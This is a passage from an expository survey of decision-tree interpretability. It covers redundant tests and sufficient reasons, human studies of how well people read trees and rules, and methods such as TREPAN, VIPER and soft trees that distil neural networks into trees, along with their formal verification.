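| Mushrooms | ITI | 12 | 50% | 31% |
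| Heart scans (SPECT) | IAI | 23 | 60% | 51% |
| Heart scans (SPECT) | ITI | 8 | 87% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | IAI | 61 | 0% | 0% |
| Handwritten digits | ITI | 469 | 25% | 86% |
| Letters | IAI | 64 | 1% | 0% |
| Letters | ITI | 2,429 | 6% | 7% |

The letter and digit datasets probably score low on redundancy because they have many classes. A test is redundant only if the prediction stays the same whatever the test's answer, and that is less likely when neighbouring leaves can predict any of 26 letters.

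The last column counts every combination of feature values equally, including ones that may never occur in practice, so it doesn't measure the share of real patients or applicants who would receive a redundant explanation. The definition of a sufficient reason has a similar weakness, since it requires the prediction to hold even for impossible cases. Izza and colleagues offer a version of their method that accepts rules about which combinations can't occur, and excluding those combinations can make some reasons shorter.

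They also checked 24 trees from textbooks, surveys and other publications, some dating back to the early years of tree learning. Every tree had redundant paths, with shares ranging from 11% to 80%. They chose these trees to illustrate the problem, so the figures are not an estimate of how common redundant paths are in published trees generally.

The results for optimal trees are harder to reconcile with Rudin's position. OSDT and its successor GOSDT search for the kind of small, accurate tree that Rudin recommends. In four published trees from these programs, 55% to 75% of the paths contained redundant tests. One path in a tic-tac-toe tree tests five squares, but the values of two corners are enough to determine the prediction.

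Izza and colleagues report some extreme cases among deeper trees. One path in an ITI tree for a thyroid dataset has 40 tests, but its sufficient reasons involve only five or six features. Part of that gap comes from testing the same feature repeatedly. In the "adult" income dataset, one path has 16 tests although the data have only 12 features. Merging repeated tests, such as "age over 30" and "age over 40", into one condition would shorten such a path without any analysis of sufficient reasons, so comparing the number of tests with the number of features in a sufficient reason somewhat overstates what the method adds.

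A test that is redundant for the predicted class may still matter for other outputs, such as the prediction's confidence. The 2020 paper by Izza and colleagues includes an IAI tree that predicts whether people will play tennis. It predicts play in normal humidity, and in high humidity only if the sky is overcast. "Overcast" is therefore a sufficient reason for predicting play on a humid, overcast day. But the tree attaches 83.3% confidence to only one of its two "play" leaves, so humidity can change the prediction's confidence. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, gives a broader definition for numerical outputs, under which a reason must keep the output within a chosen distance of its original value. A lender or court that uses the probability and not just the class would need such a definition.

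### Whether redundancy makes trees uninterpretable

Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means having short explanations. They think the better argument for trees is that a program can quickly compute exact explanations for them.

A path with a redundant test is still a true rule. Everyone who is sheltered in wet weather should leave the umbrella, and the path correctly records the tests that led to that advice. Someone working through the tree by hand has to check the weather before getting to the test for shelter. A person can still follow the rule, but may draw the wrong inference from it, because people naturally assume that a listed condition mattered. The defendant in the COMPAS example therefore needs the sufficient reason, while a programmer tracing a fault in the tree needs the path.

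Removing redundancy takes too little time for speed to be a serious objection. IAI took 70 seconds on average to train a tree, and the clean-up took 0.06 seconds. For ITI the clean-up took longer than the training, but still only 0.29 seconds on average. However, Michie and Shapiro wanted rules that people could check mentally, and a shorter rule can be harder to check that way. To check a path, a reader follows a single line of questions, but to check that "soaked" is sufficient, the reader has to rule out every path to "use". That is easy with one such path and tedious with twenty, so in larger trees most readers would have to trust the program that shortened the rule.

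In reply, McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), from Rudin's group, convert the whole tree into a minimal formula that lists alternative conditions for each class (*Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*). For the umbrella, the formula would be "leave it if the weather is dry or blustery, or you are sheltered, or you are soaked". It has no redundant conditions and does not depend on the order of the questions. It can also give an answer when a fact is missing. If the weather is unknown, the original tree cannot get past its root, but the formula still gives "leave it" for someone who is soaked.

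Their measurements show how arbitrary the order of tests can be. On the COMPAS data, a search for all nearly optimal trees found 12,785 on average, but these represented only 2,135 different ways of classifying people. Much of the choice among good trees is therefore between different arrangements of the same model. Rudin had welcomed having many good models because an expert could choose the most readable one. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that sufficient reasons are the same for every tree that computes the same function, so these reasons don't depend on which arrangement the program returns.

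Marques-Silva and Ignatiev object that converting the whole tree can be extremely slow. On a deliberately difficult 45-node tree they designed, the software that McTavish and colleagues used had not finished after almost 42 hours. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's own algorithm found one sufficient reason in a similar tree with 6,003 nodes in under four minutes. McTavish and colleagues expect the conversion to be fast for trees with few leaves, the kind people would want to read anyway. The two methods also suit different tasks, since one sufficient reason is enough to explain a single decision, while an auditor benefits from a compact account of the whole tree.

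*ReasonX* (2026) objects that work on sufficient reasons assumes shorter explanations are better, and that these reasons don't suit cases where some facts are unknown. For example, if a tree depends only on whether $x_2$ is at least 1 and an applicant hasn't given $x_2$, different values lead to different classes, so there is no prediction to give a reason for. This is a real limit, although the algorithms of Marques-Silva and Ignatiev can detect whether the known facts settle the class. *ReasonX* also describes finding sufficient reasons as generally intractable, which is true for many kinds of model but not for finding one reason in an ordinary decision tree.

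Other recent work gives the reader more than one short rule. In an example from *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026), a small tree returns "yes" for a patient called Susan, who is at least 55, is overweight and has blood type A. Her age and blood type are together sufficient for this decision, as are her age and weight. A more general version of the first reason also covers blood type B, which would have led to the same decision. The method also lists necessary reasons, which are conditions that every sufficient reason meets. In this case, they are that Susan is at least 55, and that she is overweight or has blood type A. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) also generates several types of explanation within one logic program, for single trees and for ensembles.

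Izza and colleagues justify their preference for short reasons by citing research on the limits of human decision-makers. Their experiments measured the trees and the running times but did not test whether people understood the shortened reasons better than the full paths.

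## Experiments on how well people read trees and rules

Izza and colleagues assumed that people would do better with shorter explanations. Other researchers have shown people trees and rules and recorded how quickly and accurately they answered questions. Such experiments are uncommon, and they don't all measure the same ability.

In some experiments, people work out a model's output for a given case. In others, they predict what would happen if a fact were different, judge whether the model has made a mistake, or do a task after studying the rules. Someone can do well on one of these and badly on another, so the claim that people understand trees means little unless we know which task they did.

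### Tables against trees

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared the three formats for credit decisions. A decision table is a grid of conditions and outcomes, and in the version the researchers favoured, each case matches exactly one entry. Business students who had never used any of the formats classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. They were more accurate, faster and more confident with tables than with trees or rules, and they preferred tables.

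This result counts against the view that trees are the most readable format, though it may partly reflect the choice of beginners, who have all read tables before. *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) describes a survey in which Allahyari and Lavesson showed pairs of models to 50 students, who judged the trees more understandable than the rules. But the students only gave their impressions and did not have to use the models.

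### Working out the output

Piltaver and colleagues ran their own study with 69 researchers and students, mostly in computing. The trees sorted animals into classes such as mammal, fish and insect, and had between 3 and 11 leaves. Everyone classified animals, and 52 people went on to three further tasks:

| Task | Correct answers | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
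| Say which facts would have to change, stay the same or not matter for the animal to get a different class | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Find the unusual property in a class, such as birds that can't fly | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

Participants made so few classification mistakes that Piltaver and colleagues attributed them to random slips. The researchers had chosen animals as the subject so that all participants would know it equally well. This choice may also make the trees seem easier to read than they are, because anyone who reads that an animal has feathers can answer "bird" without looking at the tree.

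Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, removed this kind of help by using made-up data with variables named "a", "b" and so on. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried their best. Each person worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs, converted to yes or no) and a neural network with only three hidden units. For each model, participants first computed the output for one case, which tests what Lipton calls simulatability, and then gave the output after a small change to one input.

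| Model | Output correct | What-if correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Trees did best on every measure, and the gaps between trees and the other models are far too large to be due to chance. But 77% is a weak score on a yes/no question, where guessing gets about 50%. If everyone who couldn't follow the tree guessed, only about 54% of participants could follow it.

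Several differences could explain why this result is so much worse than the one for animals. Here the variables had no meaning, the tests compared numbers (some of them negative) with thresholds, and the participants were members of the public. Piltaver and colleagues also made people answer a practice question correctly before each task. The two studies differ in too many ways to say which difference mattered most.

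The neural network did poorly partly because participants had to multiply and add by hand. Some took more than half an hour. This is a fair test of simulatability, but it doesn't measure how well people would understand a network from a summary or a picture.

### Asking what would change

In Slack and colleagues' experiment, people answered the what-if question about trees as accurately as the first question, and faster. They could follow the tree again with one number changed, often along much of the same path.

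Other versions of the task are harder. Piltaver and colleagues gave people an animal and a different class, and asked which facts would have to change for the tree to put the animal in that class, which would have to stay the same, and which were irrelevant. To answer, people had to find a suitable leaf and work backwards. Data-mining experts got 96% right and students 83%, although both groups were nearly perfect at classifying. The task also resembles the problem of redundant tests, since the reader has to recognise which facts make no difference.

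*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) found a larger drop with decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules that a reader can check in any order. The rules recommended recipes or medicines for imaginary aliens, so participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Participants predicted a suitable recommendation, checked a given one, or said whether changing one observation would affect whether it was correct. In the experiments that varied the size of the rule set, the question about changing an observation took about 14 seconds longer than prediction for recipes and 21 seconds longer for medicines, and the odds of a correct answer were more than three quarters lower.

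To answer Lage and colleagues' change question, people have to evaluate the rules twice, once for the original facts and once for the new ones. A defendant who asks "would the prediction have been different without my juvenile record?" faces a similar task. If an experiment shows that people can follow a path to its leaf, that is therefore weak evidence that they can use a tree to contest a decision.

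### What slows readers down

Piltaver and colleagues varied the number of leaves, the number of branches at each node and question depth, their term for the depth of the deepest leaf needed to answer a question. Question depth mattered most. In the classification task, they compared questions that differed by one level of depth, using trees with the same number of leaves and branches. The deeper question took significantly longer to answer in 13 of 18 comparisons, and people rated it significantly harder in 16. They were no less accurate on the deeper questions. In the other tasks, accuracy tended to fall with depth, but the differences were not statistically significant.

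These counts show that the effect is consistent, but not how many seconds each level adds. In the task about changing an animal's class, people also had to click once for each level, so some of the extra time there was spent clicking rather than thinking.

More leaves slowed people down only when the question was not trivial. Someone who needs a fact near the root can ignore the rest of the tree. When people rated entire trees, however, the number of leaves correlated with their ratings at 0.97 across 11 trees, compared with 0.57 for depth. Participants also saw little difference between two nine-leaf trees with depths of two and four. This supports Lipton's distinction between the size of a path, which matters for one decision, and the size of the tree in leaves, which matters for an overall impression.

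People took longer to answer harder questions when nodes had more branches. But among participants with a clear preference, about half preferred a deeper tree with two branches per node and about half preferred a shallower one with three.

Negation had a larger effect than depth, number of leaves or branching. When a statement contained a "not", people took longer to check it against the tree, found the task harder and made more mistakes. Piltaver and colleagues tested negation in the statements, not in the tree's own tests. If negation also makes paths harder to read, it would be a particular problem for trees that look for any one of several warning signs, because their longest paths are mostly "no" answers.

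Slack and colleagues counted the basic operations a computer performs to run each model. In their example tree, a case that reaches a leaf at depth 5 takes 17 operations and one at depth 10 takes 32. As this count rose, people read trees less accurately and took longer. They plot the relationship but don't give a rate, such as the loss of accuracy per level.

Lage and colleagues do give rates, in seconds:

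| Added to the rule set | Recipes | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each line's output | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more intermediate concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Only the effect of new concepts is statistically clear in both settings. The effects of lines and output terms are clear in one, which is the recipe setting according to the text but the medicine setting according to the reported p-values. Repetition had no significant effect in either. Gaines criticized trees for repeating the same tests on several branches, but repetition seems to hinder readers little, at least in a flat list of six rules.

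None of these additions significantly reduced accuracy, but this is limited reassurance because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy ahead of speed and excluded anyone who failed the practice questions. Of the 900 people recruited, 367 remained. The response times therefore describe people who had already shown that they could use such rules, and who could slow down when the rules became difficult.

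### When naming an idea helps

An intermediate concept is a combination of conditions that the rules use more than once. Lage and colleagues either defined it separately and gave it a name, or wrote out its conditions wherever the rules used them. People were about 8 seconds faster on the recipes and 13 seconds faster on the medicines when the conditions were written out, although the researchers had expected names to help.

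Shapiro's chess trees relied on named parts, but those names referred to ideas chess players already had, such as a double attack. The aliens' concepts were arbitrary, and each appeared only twice, so learning a name helped little. Readers also had to look elsewhere on the screen for each name's definition.

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, tested names that readers could find meaningful. Their rules came from inductive logic programming, which learns rules about relations between things from examples and background facts. In the first experiment, 78 cognitive science students read short programs defining family relations such as grandparent and ancestor. The programs called each relation "p", and participants had to answer seven questions about it and suggest a suitable name.

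Those who found the right name scored higher. For grandparent, they averaged 6.6 out of 7, compared with 5.0 for those who gave a wrong name. For ancestor, whose definition refers to itself, the scores were 5.8 and 3.1. People who understood the program would be better at both naming it and answering questions about it, so this doesn't prove that finding the name caused the better answers. Asking participants to think of a name before answering didn't help them.

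The researchers also added a helper relation meaning "parent", which cut the definition of great-grandparent from eight rules to three. Scores improved only in the hardest version, in which nothing had a meaningful name and people answered before naming, and the evidence for that improvement was marginal (p = 0.09). A shorter definition is therefore not automatically easier to understand. Meaningful names do seem to help. Programs that used ordinary words such as "mother" were easier to understand than the same programs with invented labels, and Piltaver and colleagues' participants strongly preferred trees with meaningful names to trees with random ones.

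### Learning from induced rules

Michie's "ultra-strong" standard for machine learning requires a program to teach people its rules well enough that they outperform people who only studied the data. Muggleton and colleagues tested this in their second experiment. They disguised the grandparent relation as a chemistry problem about which pairs of substances react, and gave it to 43 students who knew logic and the programming language Prolog.

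One group first tried to find the rule from examples. Only one of its 22 members succeeded, and the others averaged 1.8 out of 7 on questions about new cases. After they saw the machine's rules, their average rose to 5.2. A second group that saw the rules without first trying to find them scored 4.3, which was not significantly different from 5.2, so most of the improvement seems to come from the rules rather than from practice.

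The experiment meets Michie's standard, though only for one concept, which people find hard to discover but fairly easy to apply once someone explains it. Even with the explanation, students with a background in logic got at least a quarter of the questions wrong.

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) found that rules can also make people perform worse. They began with noughts and crosses but saw no consistent effect in three trials, probably because many adults already played well. They then disguised the game as a contest for islands and resources. Participants chose moves in positions they could win in one, two or three moves. During training, everyone learned which of two moves was right, and half also saw an explanation in words and pictures based on the machine's rules.

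The main comparison involved 58 people recruited online, with 29 in each group:

- For wins in one move, the explanation made no clear difference.
- For wins in two moves, the group with explanations did better (p = 0.028). The rule says to create two threats at once while leaving the opponent with none. The opponent can block only one of them.
- For wins in three moves, the group with explanations got worse after training (p = 0.005). Here the rule says to make one threat, and then to check that the position after the opponent's reply allows the two-move win.

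Ai and colleagues explain this with a "cognitive window". Rules help only if they are short enough for people to learn and applying them takes clearly less mental work than solving the problem directly. The rule for one-move wins saves no work. The written rule for three-move wins has seven parts, and people seem to have remembered only some of them. Nobody who wrote about a three-move position described the strategy well.

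This experiment doesn't independently test the idea, though it is plausible, because Ai and colleagues used participants' written answers to estimate how many parts people could learn, then used that estimate to explain the same participants' scores. The analysis also left out people who started out very good or very bad at the game, and a small student sample showed no significant effect. Ai and colleagues suggest teaching complicated rules in stages, which is the subject of *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022).

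A correct rule can still harm someone who has to learn it and use it from memory. This is more of a concern for a doctor who is expected to learn a tree and apply it at the bedside than for a loan applicant who can keep the rule in view.

### Noticing that the model is wrong

In some of the tasks above, people check whether a statement or recommendation agrees with the model. They don't compare the model with the world, which they would need to do to find a fault in it.

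*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The models were all linear rather than trees, so they predicted a price by adding up the features, each multiplied by a fixed weight. Participants saw the same predictions, but the model used either two or eight features, and its formula was either shown or hidden.

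People who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model with its formula hidden, even though following them would have made their own estimates more accurate.

Surprisingly, people who could see the model's formula corrected a large pricing error less than people who couldn't. The apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model's price was far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom without adjusting for this unusual combination. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the formula made no significant difference to how far people departed from the model's price.

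Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula took up people's attention, so they overlooked the unusual apartment. Two later experiments support this. When people estimated every price before seeing the model, those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than people had in the earlier experiments. When a message pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared.

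It isn't clear how far this applies to trees. A path has no weights to multiply, so it may leave the reader more attention for the case itself. But a path that tests only floor area and bathrooms would not remind the reader to check the number of bedrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recommend testing such matters with users rather than trusting the designer's intuition, and their own results support this advice.

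### Larger trees and learned tests

The trees in Piltaver and colleagues' study had at most 11 leaves, while a letter-recognition tree that Izza and colleagues analysed had 2,429 paths, so we can't extrapolate from one to the other. People might cope with a single short path in the large tree, but we can learn little from these experiments about whether anyone could audit all of its paths. That would take hours of sustained work, and the participants answered separate questions that took seconds or minutes.

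The participants were also mostly students, computing researchers and people recruited online, who had at most a small payment or a place in a ranking at stake. Experience can make a large difference. In Piltaver and colleagues' hardest task, finding the unusual property of a class, experts got 89% right and students 64%. Doctors or loan officers would know less about trees than those experts but more about the cases, and experiments with animals, aliens and invented variables don't show how well they would do overall.

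All these trees and rules used symbolic tests, and participants received facts that were correct by definition. The results therefore don't show whether readers would notice a learned test that detects something other than what its label describes. Researchers have also run a reader study with trees that classify images, where this problem can arise.

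## Trees trained to imitate a neural network

The people in those experiments read the models that produced the answers. Researchers also offer trees as explanations of a different model, a neural network. They run the trained network on many cases and fit a decision tree to its outputs instead of to the true classes. This is a form of distillation, and the network is often called the teacher.

### Fidelity and TREPAN

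The usual measure of such a tree is its fidelity, or how often it agrees with the network. Suppose a network classifies 100 loan applications and gets 90 right, and a tree gives the same answer as the network on 95 of them. The tree's fidelity is 95%, but its accuracy could be anything from 85% to 95%, depending on which is right in the five cases where they disagree. High fidelity can also be easy to achieve. If the network refuses 95 of the 100 applicants, a single leaf that always answers "refuse" has 95% fidelity but doesn't explain why the network approved the other five.

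This use of trees goes back to TREPAN, a program that Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, designed to work with any kind of classifier. An ordinary tree-building program runs short of examples near the leaves, because each split divides the data further. TREPAN can get more by querying the network. Before it chooses a test, it collects at least 1,000 cases that would reach the node, making up new ones where necessary, and labels them with the network's answers. It expands the node with the highest value of

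$$\text{share of cases reaching the node} \times (1 - \text{fidelity at the node})$$

A node that 30% of cases reach, with 80% fidelity, scores 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06. It comes before a node that 5% of cases reach, with 50% fidelity, which scores 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025. A test can also check whether at least two of three conditions hold.

Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 inner nodes and compared them with trees that C4.5, Quinlan's successor to ID3, learned directly from the data:

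| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The imitating trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all four tasks, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. They were also smaller, with an average of 10 inner nodes for protein-coding DNA, compared with 155 for C4.5. The promoter trees' predictions matched the true labels more often than they matched the network's predictions, so the trees are better at classifying promoters than at explaining the network.

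TREPAN generates cases by drawing each feature's value separately, so it can query the network on combinations that never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Part of the tree may then describe how the network classifies such cases.

Fidelity also doesn't measure whether the tree has captured what the network learned about the world. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted simple models to regression networks and found that some with high fidelity had lost the accuracy gains that made the network worth using. Several predicted worse than linear models trained directly on the data.

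### VIPER and game-playing trees

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy by trying actions and collecting rewards. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, turned neural-network policies into hard trees with symbolic tests, such as whether a ball is left of a certain point. They wanted policies they could prove safe, and cared less about whether people could read them.

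Copying a policy is harder than copying a classifier. If the tree makes a small mistake, the game moves into a situation that the network would never have reached, and for which the tree has no examples. Their algorithm, VIPER, therefore collects examples from the tree's own games:

1. Play several games with the current policy. In the first round this is the network, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
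2. For every state that came up, record the action the network would have taken, and add it to the examples from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from all the examples, choosing states more often if a bad action there would be costly.
4. Fit a new tree to this training set with CART, a standard tree-building program.
5. Repeat, and keep the tree that performs best.

The weight in step 3 is

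$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the total future reward if the network plays from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the total if the player first takes action $a$ and the network then takes over. If the network would earn 20 points from a state and the worst action would reduce this to 19, the state's weight is 1. A state where the worst action would reduce the total from 20 to 5 has a weight of 15, so it appears 15 times as often in training as the first.

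VIPER does not aim for the highest fidelity to the expert. Bastani and colleagues explain why with a corridor that has a large prize just off its left-hand side and a slightly smaller one at the right end. The expert walks left, then steps aside to collect the larger prize. Always walking left matches the expert in all but one state yet earns nothing, while always walking right earns nearly the full reward despite disagreeing with the expert almost everywhere.

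The weighting made the tree much smaller in the Atari game Pong. VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAgger, an older method that weights all disagreements equally, needed 7,967.

| Task | Tree size (nodes) | Tree's reward | Network's reward | What they verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | How far five states can shift before the action changes |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | The tree never loses, after a repair |
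| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 | 200 | 200 | The pole stays up for the first 10 steps |
| Half-cheetah (simulated running) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | Nothing |

In cart-pole, the policy pushes a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. The tree for this task is easy to read because it has only three nodes and one test. The half-cheetah tree also has a symbolic test at each inner node, but it's far too large to read as a whole.

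### What verification exposed

Threshold tests divide the possible states into boxes, and a hard tree takes the same action everywhere within a box. If the physics is also simple, a researcher can write the whole game as a set of linear inequalities and use a solver to search for a game the tree loses. If the solver proves there is none, the tree cannot lose.

Bastani and colleagues used a solver to check a tree that plays simplified Pong, in which a ball bounces around a frictionless box with a paddle at the bottom. They asked whether a ball starting in the upper half always comes back up within 40 steps. The tree had scored perfectly in 50 test games, but the solver found a case where it loses. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and can miss it.

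Examining this game by hand revealed a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action. Adding a node at the top of the tree, with a safer action for that region, fixed this. Making the paddle slightly longer also worked. After either change, the solver proved that the tree never loses, and every check took under five seconds.

In a footnote, they add that the original network did not have this fault, though they could not know whether it had others. An auditor who took the tree as a description of the network would have reported a fault the network didn't have.

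The cart-pole proof is much narrower because it covers only ten steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, used VIPER to extract 21 trees for the standard version of the task, in which the cart must also stay within bounds, and checked them with a verifier that can cover more steps. They could not prove any of the trees safe for 200 steps, and for 20 of them they found starting positions that led to failure. One of the best trees failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starts. A test of 1,000 games would have about one chance in 8,000 of including such a start, and a ten-step proof would not reveal the failure either.

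König and colleagues also use the failures to repair trees. They trace each failing region back to earlier states and train the tree further from there. For trees trained without a teacher, this raised the average number of provably safe cart-pole steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7. The same amount of extra training from ordinary starting states raised it to at least 85.2, so much of the improvement came from training longer. The verifier ran out of memory before it could prove any cart-pole tree safe for all 200 steps. On a task where a car must rock its way out of a valley, 53 of 60 repair attempts ended with a full proof, compared with 46 of 60 for ordinary training.

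### A soft tree that reads handwritten digits

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, worked with images, where there are no ready-made facts for symbolic tests to use. Each inner node of their tree has a filter, a set of learned weights with one for every pixel. The probability of taking the right-hand branch at node $i$ is

$$p_i(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{w}_i + b_i), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

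where $\mathbf{x}$ lists the brightness of the pixels, $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the filter and $b_i$ is a learned constant. A weighted sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives 0.88. Each leaf holds a fixed set of probabilities for the ten digits.

A convolutional network classified 99.21% of the test images correctly. Frosst and Hinton's soft tree of depth 8 reached 94.45% when trained on the true labels, and 96.76% when trained on a mixture of the true labels and the network's predictions. The second tree still made about four times as many mistakes as the network.

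A reader can view each node's filter as an image with light and dark patches. In a smaller tree of depth 4, one node near the bottom only has to separate 3s from 8s, and its filter responds to strokes in the two places that would close a 3 into an 8. This explains the node well, but only if the reader knows that 3 and 8 are the only digits left. The filter at the root has to divide all ten digits into two groups, and there may be no short description of what it detects.

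Frosst and Hinton argue that people can engage with these tests directly because each one applies to the image itself, not to features that earlier layers have computed. This is an advantage over a deep network. But a standard digit image has 784 pixels, so working through one path of eight tests by hand would take 6,272 multiplications. Even this short path therefore fails Lipton's test of simulatability, and few of its tests have a name. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, make a similar complaint about soft trees in general, because their nodes usually combine many features.

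### When the likeliest path gives the wrong answer

Soft routing creates a further problem. Suppose a soft tree with three leaves has to decide whether a case is positive:

| Leaf | Probability of reaching it | Positive rate at the leaf | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.360 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.070 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.455 |

Leaf A is the most likely leaf, and its output is "positive". But the weighted sum is 0.455, so a model with a cut-off of 0.5 outputs "negative". Presenting the path to A as the reason for this decision would therefore give a reason for the opposite decision. The same can happen in any tree that averages over its leaves, including neurosymbolic trees.

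Frosst and Hinton avoid this by defining the tree's output as the answer at the most likely leaf, so a single path leads to the answer the model gives. They found that averaging all the leaves was only marginally more accurate, and a full explanation of the average would have to include every filter in the tree.

The path still leaves something out, because a leaf is the likeliest only in comparison with the others. If leaf A hangs directly from the root, the root test gives the branch to A a probability of 0.40 and the other branch 0.60. The path to A, the likeliest leaf, therefore starts with the less probable branch. A reader who took the more probable branch at every node would end up at B and conclude "negative".

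Sharper tests, which give probabilities closer to 0 or 1, reduce the problem. Frosst and Hinton sharpen the tests by multiplying the weighted sum by a constant. A sum of 1 gives a probability of 0.73, and multiplying the sum by 5 raises the probability to 0.993. Another option is to convert the trained soft tree into a hard one that tests a single feature at each node. Marton and colleagues found that this can greatly reduce a policy's performance, and *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* reports large drops on several control tasks.

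### Explaining the network or replacing it

Rudin's objection that an imitation can match a model's outputs for different reasons applies to both VIPER and the digit tree. In Atari Pong, the network received raw images, while VIPER's tree received numbers such as the ball's position and speed, so the tree cannot show how the network uses the images. Frosst and Hinton say that their digit tree works in a completely different way from the network.

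*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found a similar gap when researchers study an open language model in place of a closed one. The two models can make the same predictions while relying on different parts of the input.

High fidelity may not be enough to carry a safety result over from the tree to the network. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, tried to carry one over for simulated drones that exchange messages while searching a grid for targets. Their trees had 97.9% fidelity and about 1,800 inner nodes each. Fidelity was only 78.2% when the trees used the drones' raw observations, so the other 19.7 percentage points depended on hand-designed features.

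A model checker found that the trees met 16 of 18 requirements, including a collision probability of 0.3% against a limit of 1%. To carry such a result over to the network, Farooq and Iqbal derive the bound

$$p_{\text{network}} \le p_{\text{tree}} + H\varepsilon$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $\varepsilon$ is the share of decisions on which tree and network differ. With 200 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.021$, the second term is 4.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound says nothing. For it to keep the network's collision risk below 1%, the tree would need a fidelity of about 99.997%.

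Farooq and Iqbal therefore ran the networks in simulation, and collisions occurred in 0.2% of episodes. This is reassuring, but it comes from testing the networks and doesn't follow from the proof. The trees and networks differed more on other results. For example, the trees' estimated chance of capturing every target was 43.8%, while the networks captured every target in 48.2% of episodes.

The best reply to the objection is to discard the network and use the tree, as Frosst and Hinton recommend. Using the tree itself is also what makes VIPER's proofs useful. The tree's path then describes the system that makes the decision. After training, the tree only has to perform well enough, and its fidelity to the network no longer matters.

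The reward lost by replacing a network with a tree varies greatly between tasks. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distilled networks into trees of up to 1,024 leaves. The reward fell only from 500 to 488 on cart-pole, but it fell from 8,898 to 5,023 on half-cheetah and from 3,917 to 1,815 on a simulated walker. In one lunar-landing task, the tree scored higher than the network, 233 against 149.

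Ringer and Tokic then removed branches that the policy rarely used, checking the reward after each cut. They reduced the cart-pole tree to six leaves with no loss of performance. In another version of lunar landing, a tree with 32 leaves kept about 78% of the teacher's reward, compared with 90% for the full tree of 1,024 leaves. They measured interpretability by leaf count and left tests with readers to future work.

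Marton and colleagues' method, SYMPOL, trains a hard tree directly on the rewards instead of imitating a neural network. The tree makes ordinary yes/no decisions when choosing actions, but the training procedure treats those decisions as smooth to calculate how to adjust the tests. The resulting trees average about 50 nodes, and because they have no teacher, there is no risk of a mismatch between tree and teacher. They can still be unsafe, since the trees that König and colleagues set out to repair came from SYMPOL.

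### Checking explanations against a known rule

An auditor of a network that has to stay in use usually can't check whether an explanation is right, because nobody knows the network's true rule. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) chose the rules themselves. They generated random decision trees and trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, to follow them.

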